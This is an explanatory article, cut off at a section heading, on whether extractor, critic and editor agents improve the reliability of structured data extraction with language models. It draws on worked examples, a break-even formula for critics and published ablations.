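# Extractor, critic and editor agents in structured extraction with language models: do they improve reliability?

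## How structured extraction is divided among extractor, critic and editor

Structured extraction turns a document written for people, such as a company filing, a clinical note or a research paper, into a record with fixed fields. A schema defines the fields and their types, units and allowed values. The record is usually a JSON object, which pairs field names with values in plain text so that a database or a calculation can use them. Until recently, people entered most such records by hand, or programmers wrote rules for one kind of document at a time. Language models can follow a new schema, so companies and research groups now use them for much of this work.

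Many developers split structured extraction among several agents. An agent is a language model whose instructions give it a role, sometimes with tools such as a search function or a code interpreter. The extractor reads the document and proposes field values. The critic (also called a verifier, judge or reviewer) checks them, and the editor (or corrector, or reconciler) changes values after the criticism. Developers hope the second look will catch mistakes from the first reading. But Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026) warn in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* that every handoff between agents adds delay, cost and a new place for errors. The practical question is whether the extra agents produce better records than one well-prompted model.

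### One record, three agents

Take an invented paragraph from a company's annual report:

> Group revenue rose to £412.6 million in the year to 30 June 2025 (2024: £398.1 million). At the year end the group employed 2,140 people, of whom 310 were seasonal workers.

The schema has four fields:

```
revenue     number, millions of pounds, latest financial year
year_end    date, written YYYY-MM-DD
employees   whole number, all staff at year end, seasonal workers included
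auditor     name of the audit firm; null if the text does not give it
```

The correct record is:

```
{"revenue": 412.6, "year_end": "2025-06-30", "employees": 2140, "auditor": null}
```

Null is the correct answer when the document does not contain a value for a field. If no auditor is named in the document, for example, a model that fills in a well-known audit firm has made an error. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the extraction vendor LlamaIndex, defines the task in this way, as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data plus evidence, which is the location of each value on the page.

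The extractor receives the paragraph, the schema and its instructions. Suppose it returns a record with revenue of 398.1, the figure in brackets. The critic receives the paragraph, the schema and this record, and returns two objections. The first correctly identifies 398.1 as the 2024 figure. The second is a false alarm, meaning that it rejects a correct value. It proposes 1,830 employees on the grounds that seasonal workers are not really employees, although the schema explicitly includes them. The editor receives all of this and decides whether to accept each objection.

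| Field | Correct value | Extractor | Critic | Editor that accepts every objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revenue | 412.6 | 398.1 | proposes 412.6 | 412.6 |
| year_end | 2025-06-30 | 2025-06-30 | no objection | 2025-06-30 |
| employees | 2140 | 2140 | proposes 1830 | 1830 |
| auditor | null | null | no objection | null |

An editor that checks the second objection against the schema will reject it and produce a fully correct record. If the editor instead accepts both objections, the record still has three correct values out of four, the same as the extractor's, after two more model calls. Overwriting (the loss of a correct value during checking or revision) has then cancelled the repair. The extra agents improve the record only when they correct more values than they corrupt.

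### Where the pattern comes from

Methods in which a model criticises and rewrites answers were developed in 2023 for tasks other than extraction. Self-Refine had a model give feedback on its own output and improve it over several rounds, and Reflexion added a memory of earlier attempts. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, 2026) names both as forerunners of its own checking loop. *From Text to Insight* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues, 2024) describes Chain-of-Verification in four steps: the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model criticise and revise one another's answers. *MASTE* (2026) credits debate with making multi-agent systems popular. Software frameworks then made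 multi-agent systems easy to build: AutoGen for conversations among agents, CrewAI for teams with roles and delegation, and MetaGPT for agents that exchange messages in a prescribed structure.

### Design choices

Extractor, critic and editor can be the same model under three different prompts. Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues stress that an agent is an ordinary language model whose role as planner, extractor or verifier comes only from its prompt and tools. The argument for using different models is that a model tends to repeat its own misreadings when it checks itself, but a second model brings its own. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus fill a 76-field schema from Chinese test records and then check each other's output. DeepSeek flagged five of Qwen's seven errors and raised no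 false alarms. Qwen flagged neither of DeepSeek's two errors and wrongly flagged 13 correct fields. On three of the four inputs, it called for a threshold that the records never state but that its own extraction had added. Nine errors are a very small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that it matters which model checks which.

The errors a critic can find depend on whether it sees the source. With the record alone, it can notice a malformed date or a balance sheet that does not balance, but it cannot tell whether a plausible figure should be 398.1 or 412.6. With the source, it can compare each value with the passage behind it, but it may still miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight critic designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error, giving the critics the consultation transcript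 with each note. The critics scored the flawed note below its clean twin 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it had been omitted, where chance is 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not help much. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help, though the better of two methods built on this still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. A schema provides part of such a list in advance, so a critic that finds the auditor field empty can look for the auditor in the source. A row missing from a table of 200 shareholdings leaves no empty field, so critics probably have the same trouble with omissions from long lists.

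Developers also decide whether the critic only flags values or also deletes or replaces them, which merges it with the editor. The last agent in *MASTE*, a system that extracts opinions and their targets from text, removes unsupported items and corrects labels itself. Deletion can remove correct values. Wu and colleagues required a verbatim quote for every value and had a program blank any field whose quote did not support its value. The program blanked 61 fields, of which 53 had been correct, often because the models had abbreviated the quote or copied only part of it. A prompt can also set how readily a critic objects. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a study of planning rather than extraction, the critic approves by default and objects only to a concrete defect that a different plan would fix. The paper justifies this by citing earlier research, which found that models flag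 too much when they correct themselves.

Orchestration is the set of rules that decide when each agent runs and what input it receives. The simplest form is a single pass. Kulkarni and Kulkarni instead built a loop for company filings, in which the critic checks formats, consistency between fields and support in the source text. Each failed check produces a structured message for the editor, and the edited record goes back to the critic. After three rounds, the system stops and issues the version with the highest confidence, marked as doubtful. A loop gives agents more chances to repair a value, but also to damage one. It needs a limit on rounds because agents can otherwise keep working indefinitely on a problem they cannot solve.

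Most of these arrangements run the agents in a fixed order. In a freer design, the agents converse and a coordinating agent chooses the next step. Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues say this design trades reproducibility for adaptability, and they see a case for it when no one can know in advance whether a value is in the text, a table or a figure. They advise starting with two or three agents and adding another only when it measurably improves the result.

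### Alternatives to extra agents

The simplest alternative to a critic is a better prompt. Adding the line "the figure in brackets is the previous year's" might have prevented the revenue error above without a second call. *CroissantMiner* (2026) gives an example of a careful single prompt for extracting 30 fields that describe machine-learning datasets. The prompt assigns an expert role, bans outside knowledge, includes an instruction for every field, and adds guidance for the fields where models tend to invent values. If a three-agent system beats a bare prompt, the reason may be that its agents' prompts together contain longer instructions. Another alternative is a stronger model, which Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues report often improves results more than any change to prompt or pipeline.

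Repeated sampling runs the same extractor several times and keeps the most common value for each field. This removes errors that vary between runs, but not errors that recur. Both kinds appear in the repeat runs by Wu and colleagues. Qwen-plus changed its answer between identical requests on two fields, both of which it had got wrong on some inputs, so a vote could have helped there. The invented threshold appeared every time, so a vote would have kept it. Voting across different systems is less likely to preserve such errors. Zhang and colleagues used up to five systems per field to prepare reference answers for scanned forms, sent fields where the systems disagreed to an agent that had to inspect the page, and had a person check the result.

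Schema-constrained output works at a lower level. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding lets it choose only tokens that keep the output valid. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues point out that for a true-or-false field, this leaves two of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. The method ensures that a record has the right form but not that it is true, since 398.1 is a valid number even where it is the wrong value. *LLMStructBench* (2026) therefore scores validity and accuracy separately. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) found that models produced valid JSON for 90% of sports-results documents, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Their benchmark, from the company Contextual AI, is also called *ExtractBench* but is unrelated to the other one.

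Constrained modes can even reduce the share of valid outputs, which they are meant to increase. In the same experiments, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models now about a year old, turning on constrained mode cut that share from 51% to 37%. Most of the drop, 26 of the net 30 outputs lost, occurred because every provider's constrained mode rejected the résumé schema.

Ordinary code can do many of the checks that developers often assign to a critic. For court judgments, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a program that tests syntax and allowed values and reruns the model until the output passes; syntax errors occurred in fewer than 3% of cases. Code can also test content in subjects with their own laws, such as chemistry, where it can compute whether an extracted spectrum fits the stated molecular formula. Checking that extracted items have supporting quotes can miss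 omissions. When Wu and colleagues planted errors in a record, two passed the most lenient version of their checks. One was a test axis missing from a list, which passed because every remaining item had a genuine quote. Those checks were run by a program without a model, but Fox and colleagues measured the same weakness in model critics.

A single agent can also act as extractor, critic and editor. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which receive the document and schema as files, reread pages, write small programs, check a draft and revise it. A multi-agent system that outperforms the single-call baseline (one model, one request) may therefore still not outperform a single coding agent.

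### How researchers score a record

Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, and recall is the share of the true values that the system found. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The extractor's first record above has three non-empty values, two of them correct, and the document contains three true values, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67. If a critic blanks the wrong revenue figure, precision rises to 1, recall stays at 2/3, and F1 rises to 0.80, although the record has gained no information. Wu and colleagues calculate F1 this way, leaving out correct nulls. Zhang and colleagues credit a correct null and count a wrong one as an error, so the record scores 3/4 both before and after the deletion. A critic that mostly deletes values will therefore appear useful under the first scoring rule but not the second.

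Exact match is the share of fields whose value equals the reference, usually after a program has standardized dates and spacing. *VAREX* (2026) scores this way and pairs list entries by content, so a model isn't penalized for reading table rows in a different order. Ferguson and colleagues instead give each field its own rule. Codes must be identical, amounts must fall within a margin, and names must have the same meaning. They also separate omission (a null or absent value where the document has one) from hallucination (a value where the document has none), because the two do different harm downstream. A margin can let errors through. Kulkarni and Kulkarni accept numbers within 2% of the reference, so if the previous year's revenue in the example had been £405 million, the wrong year's figure would have counted as correct.

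Whole-document accuracy, the share of documents with every field right, is a much stricter measure. If each of 25 fields is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only 78% of documents are entirely right. On the 100 synthetic, deliberately difficult documents of *ExtractBench Pro*, GPT-6 Astra averaged an F1 of 96.3% and got 59 documents entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower F1, 93.1%, but got 61 entirely right. Zhang and colleagues ran each system only once per document, so a difference of two documents means little, but which system ranks higher can depend on the measure.

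### Reliability beyond accuracy

All these scores measure agreement with a reference, but people often use "reliable" to mean something else, such as giving the same answer twice. Setting a model's temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero does not guarantee this, because Qwen-plus changed its answers at that setting. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as the recurring invented threshold shows.

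Traceability is separate from accuracy and lags well behind it. Grounding ties each value to its supporting passage so that a reviewer can check it without searching the document. In Zhang and colleagues' *ExtractBench*, the best system, a LlamaIndex product, had a value F1 of 95.6%, but its score fell to 84.9% when each value also had to come with the right page and to 46.4% when the system had to mark the exact words.

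Finally, systems differ in whether they mark doubtful values. Marking them lets a reviewer with a thousand records work through a short list instead of having to check everything or trust everything. Wu and colleagues designed their pipeline to signal doubt by stopping whenever it cannot accept a value that the later calculation needs. Without the checks, one of 20 extractions would have run with accelerations inflated almost tenfold, because the model had copied figures in metres per second squared and labelled them as multiples of gravity. With the checks, none ran with a wrong value. A critic can serve the same purpose without an editor, provided it raises few enough false alarms that people keep reading its flags.

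## When checking and revising can raise accuracy

In the company record above, the critic's one correct objection and its one false alarm cancelled out. The same way of counting works for any number of values and gives an exact condition for when a critic and an editor raise accuracy.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the extractor's error rate, so a share 1 − e of its values is right. The critic flags a share d of the wrong values, and the editor replaces a share r of those with the right value. A share e·d·r of all values therefore goes from wrong to right. The critic also flags a share f of the correct values, which is its false-alarm rate, and a share h of these false alarms ends in a wrong value because the editor gives way. That moves a share (1 − e)·f·h from right to wrong. If the editor touches only flagged values, then:

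change in accuracy = e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·h

Suppose d = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.05 and h = 0.5, and the extractor gets 10% of values wrong. Out of 1,000 values, 100 are wrong; the critic flags 60 of them and the editor repairs 30. Of the 900 correct values, the critic flags 45 and the editor spoils about 22. Accuracy rises from 0.900 to 0.9075. With a better extractor (e = 0.03), the same critic and editor repair 9 of the 30 errors and spoil about 24 of the 970 correct values, so accuracy falls from 0.970 to about 0.955. The critic flags errors and correct values at the same rates as before, but there are fewer errors and more correct values, so nearly three quarters of its flags are now false alarms.

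Rearranging the formula, checking helps only when

d·r / (f·h) > (1 − e) / e

In this example, the left side is 12, and the right side is 9 for the first extractor and about 32 for the second. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule with two rates instead of four, a correction rate (d·r here) and a corruption rate (f·h). The right side rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, even an editor that repaired every error would lower accuracy if its corruption rate were above 1/19, or about 5%.

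The more accurate the extractor, the fewer false alarms the critic can raise before revision lowers accuracy. With d, r and h as above, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 6.7% when the extractor errs on 10% of values, below 1.9% when it errs on 3%, and below 0.6% when it errs on 1%. Telling the critic to be stricter tends to raise its false-alarm rate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes prompts that got small models to detect most errors in proofs, but with the same prompts the models rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. At e = 0.10 and h = 0.5, false alarms at that rate would lower accuracy by 17 points, while a perfect critic and editor could raise it by only 10.

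A more careful editor could also raise accuracy. If the editor reread the source before accepting an objection and h fell to 0.1, the same critic would raise the better extractor's accuracy from 0.970 to 0.974. This assumes that r stays at 0.5, which is optimistic, since an editor that doubts the critic will presumably reject some valid objections too.

These rates depend on the whole arrangement, not on any one model. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model attempted 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solution to each. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the roles were swapped, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Both models are small and old,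 but the difference is a good reason not to assume that rates measured for one pairing apply to another.

### Repeated rounds

Some systems send the edited record back to the critic. If a is accuracy before a round, accuracy after it is

a·(1 − f·h) + (1 − a)·d·r

Accuracy stops changing when the two flows balance, at a = d·r / (d·r + f·h). In the example, this limit is 0.30 / 0.325, or 0.923. Each round closes about a third of the remaining distance to the limit, whether the record starts above or below it.

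| Accuracy at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.705 | 0.776 | 0.824 | 0.923 |
| 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| 0.970 | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.923 |

The starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit, so a long enough loop erases any advantage from a good extractor. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, over five rounds of revision. The curve they calculated from a single round closely matched the measured accuracies, and the final accuracy was the same whether they set the starting accuracy artificially high or low.

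The calculation assumes that all four rates stay constant across rounds and that a value's history makes no difference. The experiments by Yang and colleagues suited that assumption because each round repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer. In an extraction loop, the critic will catch the easy errors first, leaving the ones it missed for later rounds. In an extreme case, d is 0.6 because the critic always catches the same 60% of errors and never catches the rest. With e = 0.10, 4% of values then stay wrong no matter how many rounds follow.

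*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates this effect for a series of checks that an answer must pass. Suppose half the answers start out wrong and each check lets through 30% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, 0.2% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% would be wrong. If the critic also keeps rejecting certain kinds of correct answer, later checks can undo the gain from the first ones. Han calculated these figures from assumed distributions, not from measurements of real critics.

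Results also vary in experiments with newer models. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied program repair with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4, and found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), coding agents redid long programming tasks with feedback from the previous attempt. Between the second and third attempts, the pass rate on tests of functions that had worked from the start rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex but fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6.

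The rates can also shift when the documents change. Reitich pooled rates over five difficulty levels of arithmetic, and the pooled rates predicted accuracy on a similar mix of problems to within 0.8 points on average. On a single level, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points. Rates that a developer measures on short, tidy filings may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on long, messy ones.

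### What could make the critic better than the extractor

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that checking raises accuracy even with a weak verifier, provided that the verifier's errors stay within bounds, so the critic doesn't have to be a strong model. But a critic that is the same model as the extractor, reading the same document with the same instructions, needs some advantage that the extractor lacked.

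Revision may raise accuracy because checking a candidate answer can be easier than finding one. For example, multiplying factors to check them is much easier than factoring a large number. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers without outside help. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test, revision removed 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On harder general questions, the share of answers changed from right to wrong reached 13%.

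Extraction falls somewhere in between. A critic given the value 412.6 and the sentence it came from should easily catch a miscopied digit or a wrong unit, because it reads one sentence where the extractor had to search a whole report. But to check whether some other table, 80 pages on, gives the restated figure that the schema asks for, the critic must repeat the extractor's search.

Even where checking is easier, it gets harder as extractors improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions, and found that strong models' errors are harder to detect than weak models' errors. Filtering the answers with GPT-4o shrank the accuracy gap between a small and a larger Gemma 2 model by 76%, because it helped the weaker model far more. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests a reason.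 It found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, whose errors more often lay in how it had set up the problem. If extraction follows the same pattern, d falls along with e, and the better extractor in the worked example would do even worse than 0.955 after checking.

A critic can also help by using evidence or tools that the extractor did not have. A critic with a calculator can add up a column, and one with last year's filing can detect that a figure belongs to the wrong year. Research on self-correction supports this advantage most strongly.

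A separate critic may also help simply because the record is presented to it as someone else's work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in models' own output and found that 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of them on average, although models can identify errors in user input. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, kept a wrong claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only its label, from the model's own reasoning to a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one of these outside labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

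The gain in flagging mistakes did not carry over to final answers, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Each combination had only 30 cases, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's. Still, a critic only has to flag mistakes, so the finding favours giving it the record in a fresh call over asking the extractor to look again.

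Developers can also train models to check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and also became good at checking other models' solutions. Finally, developers can use a different model as the critic, in the hope that it makes different mistakes.

### Why the critic may share the extractor's errors

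That hope is only partly justified. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

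Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated nearly every model weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct whenever they matched its own. A critic that reads the document, chooses its own value for a field and compares it with the extractor's will fail in the same way.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice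 the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

Using models from different families reduced error correlation only slightly in Chen's data. In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors on mixed questions correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

Of these measurements, the one in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is closest to a critic's work. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking a value against its quote. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ) independent judges. Here k was 9 and φ was 0.39, which gives 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges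 would almost always have been right. The sample deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so accuracy on plain facts in a filing should be higher. The correlation is still a reason to treat agreement between two extractors as weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

In the break-even condition, d is the share of this extractor's errors that the critic flags, so shared errors lower it. A critic may catch 60% of errors in general but far fewer of those it would have made itself. In the worked example with e = 0.10, the gain disappears once d drops below 0.45. For the same reason, Han argues that developers should test a critic on the extractor's real errors rather than artificial ones.

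Models may also favour their own output for reasons other than shared mistakes. Early measurements of this self-preference were hard to interpret, because a good model is often right to prefer its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this objection, noting that a model could be labelled self-preferring just because its answers were better than those of much weaker models.

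*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges marked answers against a list of specific criteria. On programming tasks, the bias ratio was 1.88 for output that the judge recognised as its own (anything above 1 means that judges favour their own work). The effect may well be weaker in extraction, because a record of dates and amounts has little style to recognise. It also isn't obvious whether the bias would reduce accuracy. A critic that is lenient towards its own model's values misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms, which could be a net benefit if the extractor is very accurate.

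### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* challenged the early enthusiasm for methods such as Self-Refine. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school maths problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. When GPT-4 revised only the answers already known to be wrong, the score rose to 195. That amounts to having a critic with no false alarms, which nobody has in practice, and some of the gains in earlier papers had depended on that kind of help.

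In their review *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which prompted models corrected themselves successfully in general tasks using only their own feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, or in tasks that suit it unusually well, such as those whose answers break into parts that can be checked separately. A record with separate fields arguably belongs to that last group, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the maths results to extraction.

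Reasoning models then moved much of the checking into the first call, because they write out long working before they answer and often stop to verify it. When *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' working, every model recovered from some of them, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

The models did less well with their own errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that their checks after a first answer mostly confirmed it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), late checks by DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by fixing the format. Late checks by another model, QwQ, corrected none and made three correct answers wrong.

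A separate second pass on newer models gives mixed results. In 2026, Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* tested repeated revision on maths and reasoning questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. The models that did not lose accuracy were those that changed a correct answer to a wrong one less than 0.5% of the time.

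The results from Stav and colleagues are somewhat more favourable. On a multiple-choice set of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro repaired a quarter of its errors and spoiled 3.5% of its correct answers. The ratio of these two rates was about 7, and at a starting accuracy of 84% it had to be just over 5 for accuracy to rise. Accuracy rose by one point, but the gain was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 20% of its errors on the same set but spoiled 38% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

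The easiest remedy in this research is to change the prompt. In Liu and Meng's tests, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 6.2 points when it revised freely. When the prompt told it to verify the answer before changing anything, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, and the share of correct answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero. The new prompt didn't make the model noticeably better at fixing wrong answers. Liu and Meng suggest that this improvement probably takes training.

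## What the builders of multi-agent extraction systems report

Most experiments on self-correction use maths problems or multiple-choice questions. The builders of multi-agent extraction systems test on documents, and most of them report large gains over a single prompt. The system usually differs from its baseline in several ways at once, so the headline figures can't be used to work out how much of a gain came from the critic or the editor. In an ablation, the builders remove one agent, run the rest again and compare the scores, which helps show how much that agent contributed. In the ablations below, removing the critic usually lowers the score by a few points, and the system keeps most of its gain over the baseline.

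### Splitting the task and checking at the end

*MASTE* extracts triplets from customer reviews. A triplet consists of the thing under review (the aspect), the words that express an opinion about it, and a label of positive, negative or neutral. Four agents run in a fixed order, each using the same model with a different prompt. The first lists the aspects, and a program discards any that do not appear in the sentence. The second looks for the shortest phrase that expresses an opinion about each aspect, and the third adds the labels. The fourth is the combined critic and editor mentioned earlier. It deletes unsupported triplets, corrects labels, trims phrases, merges duplicates and adds anything the others missed.

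The test covered 1,468 sentences about restaurants and laptops, and a triplet counted as correct only if all three parts matched the reference. With GPT-4o, now an old model, a plain prompt reached an average F1 of 31.0 across the four datasets. A prompt with worked examples reached 53.7, and the four agents reached 67.3 without examples. When the builders removed the final check, the average fell to 62.5, so the check accounts for about 5 of the 36 points between the plain prompt and the full system. On laptop reviews, the difference was only 1.6 points.

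Much of the remaining gain may come from a single instruction to extract the shortest phrase. This matters because "very clean" is scored as wrong if the reference has "clean". The second and fourth agents' prompts include this instruction, but the plain prompt does not. The ablations fit this explanation. Removing either agent lowers F1 by 5 to 8 points, but removing both lowers it by 27, to 40.8. A single prompt that listed the steps of the task without this instruction scored about the same (41.2). *MASTE* does not include the obvious control, a single prompt with both the steps and the instruction.

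The plain prompt is also an odd baseline because the even older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 40.4 with it, nine points more than GPT-4o. A weaker model should not win by that much, so the scores probably depend on how closely a model's default output matches the annotators' conventions. Among newer models, the four agents scored 27 points higher than the plain prompt with Seed 2.0 Pro, 14 higher with Gemini 3 Flash and only 5 higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

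Annotators' conventions matter just as much for biomedical names. *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMA, a system built around these conventions. One agent reads labelled training sentences and writes down the rules the annotators seem to have followed. Another tries each rule on the training data, and the system keeps the ten best-supported rules for each type of name. For a new sentence, a planning agent proposes names with their types, reasons and confidence scores, and a coding agent turns the proposals into structured objects. A verifier then checks that each name appears in the sentence and has an allowed type, and it can send a faulty object back as many as three times.

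With DeepSeek V4 Pro, GAMA beat the best of three earlier methods by 7.2 points of F1 on disease names and 6.1 on gene names, but lost by 2.1 on a dataset with five types of name. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, it led by only 0.04 and 0.2 points on two datasets and lost by 2.9 on the third. Removing the written rules lowered the score by an average of 2.5 points over the six tests, and removing the verification loop lowered it by 1.8.

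In one of those ablations, on disease names with Gemini, GAMA scored 79.2 without its verification loop, below all three of the earlier methods (81.7 to 82.3). The loop added 3.1 points, which only brought GAMA level with them. So the critic seems to have corrected errors that the rest of the pipeline had introduced, and it may add less when it checks the output of a single good prompt.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Extraction of Evaluation Objects from Academic Review Texts*, also distinguish the effect of the agents from that of the rules. Their three agents find candidates, classify them and review the result. Based on ablations, the researchers attribute better recall and stability to the agents, and better classification to the written rules about category boundaries.

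### Sending only the hard sentences to more agents

In *CROSSAGENTIE*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave each type of entity and relation its own agent, such as one for people and another for organisations. When two agents claimed the same words for different types, they debated. This design wastes computation, because a typical sentence contains only one or two of the types in a long schema. In *SMADE-IE*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system and counted 4,766 debates over ten test settings. In 3,100 of them, neither side was arguing for the correct type.

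SMADE-IE tries to avoid this waste with a router, an agent that first reads the sentence, lists the types it probably contains and rates its difficulty. For an easy sentence, one agent then extracts everything and a second, the verifier, deletes wrong items and adds missing ones. In one published trace, the extractor labelled "Blender" a work of art. The verifier changed the label to organisation because the sentence mentioned an interview with Blender, which is a magazine.

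A harder sentence goes to one agent for each likely type, and another agent looks for types the router left out. If several agents claim the same words, each presents a case in a fixed format: a claim, quoted evidence, the reasoning that connects them and a possible objection. AlignScore, a small separate model, rates how well the sentence supports each case. The agents with the two highest-rated cases then challenge each other's evidence for up to three rounds, stopping early if the scores settle or one agent is clearly ahead.

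Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo on samples of 200 to 446 texts per dataset. They report a partial F1, which credits overlapping words, and a strict F1, which requires exact boundaries. On entities, SMADE-IE averaged a partial F1 of 57.3, compared with 42.7 for a single prompt covering all types. On relations between entities, the figures were 22.4 and 18.5.

The ablations show where some of the improvement came from. On entities in scientific abstracts, the single-prompt baseline had a partial F1 of 35.4 and the full system 46.6. The system's own extractor, with no verifier, specialists or debate, already scored 43.4. So 8 of the 11 points came from a better prompt, and perhaps the router's shortlist of types, before any agent checked the output. The verifier added 2.8 points, but only 0.8 under strict scoring. On one relation dataset, the extractor alone also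 supplied 8 of the 11 points, and the verifier added 1.4.

Checking mattered more when the system had to extract entities and relations together. On news articles from the *New York Times*, removing the debate from the path for hard sentences lowered partial F1 from 29.7 to 24.2. On another news dataset, the debate also added about 5 points, but the choice of relevant types added 11. Routing also cut the number of debates to 660 over the ten settings, but the correct type was missing from 412 of them, nearly two thirds. In those cases, only a better first proposal could have helped.

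With newer models, SMADE-IE still scored higher than the single prompt on entities. Its strict F1 on one dataset was 69.7 against the single prompt's 66.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73.0 against 68.8 with Gemini 3 Flash, and 71.0 against 57.4 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the one relation dataset in this comparison, the single prompt had the higher partial F1 with all three models, but SMADE-IE had the higher strict F1.

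### Letting agents challenge and repair records

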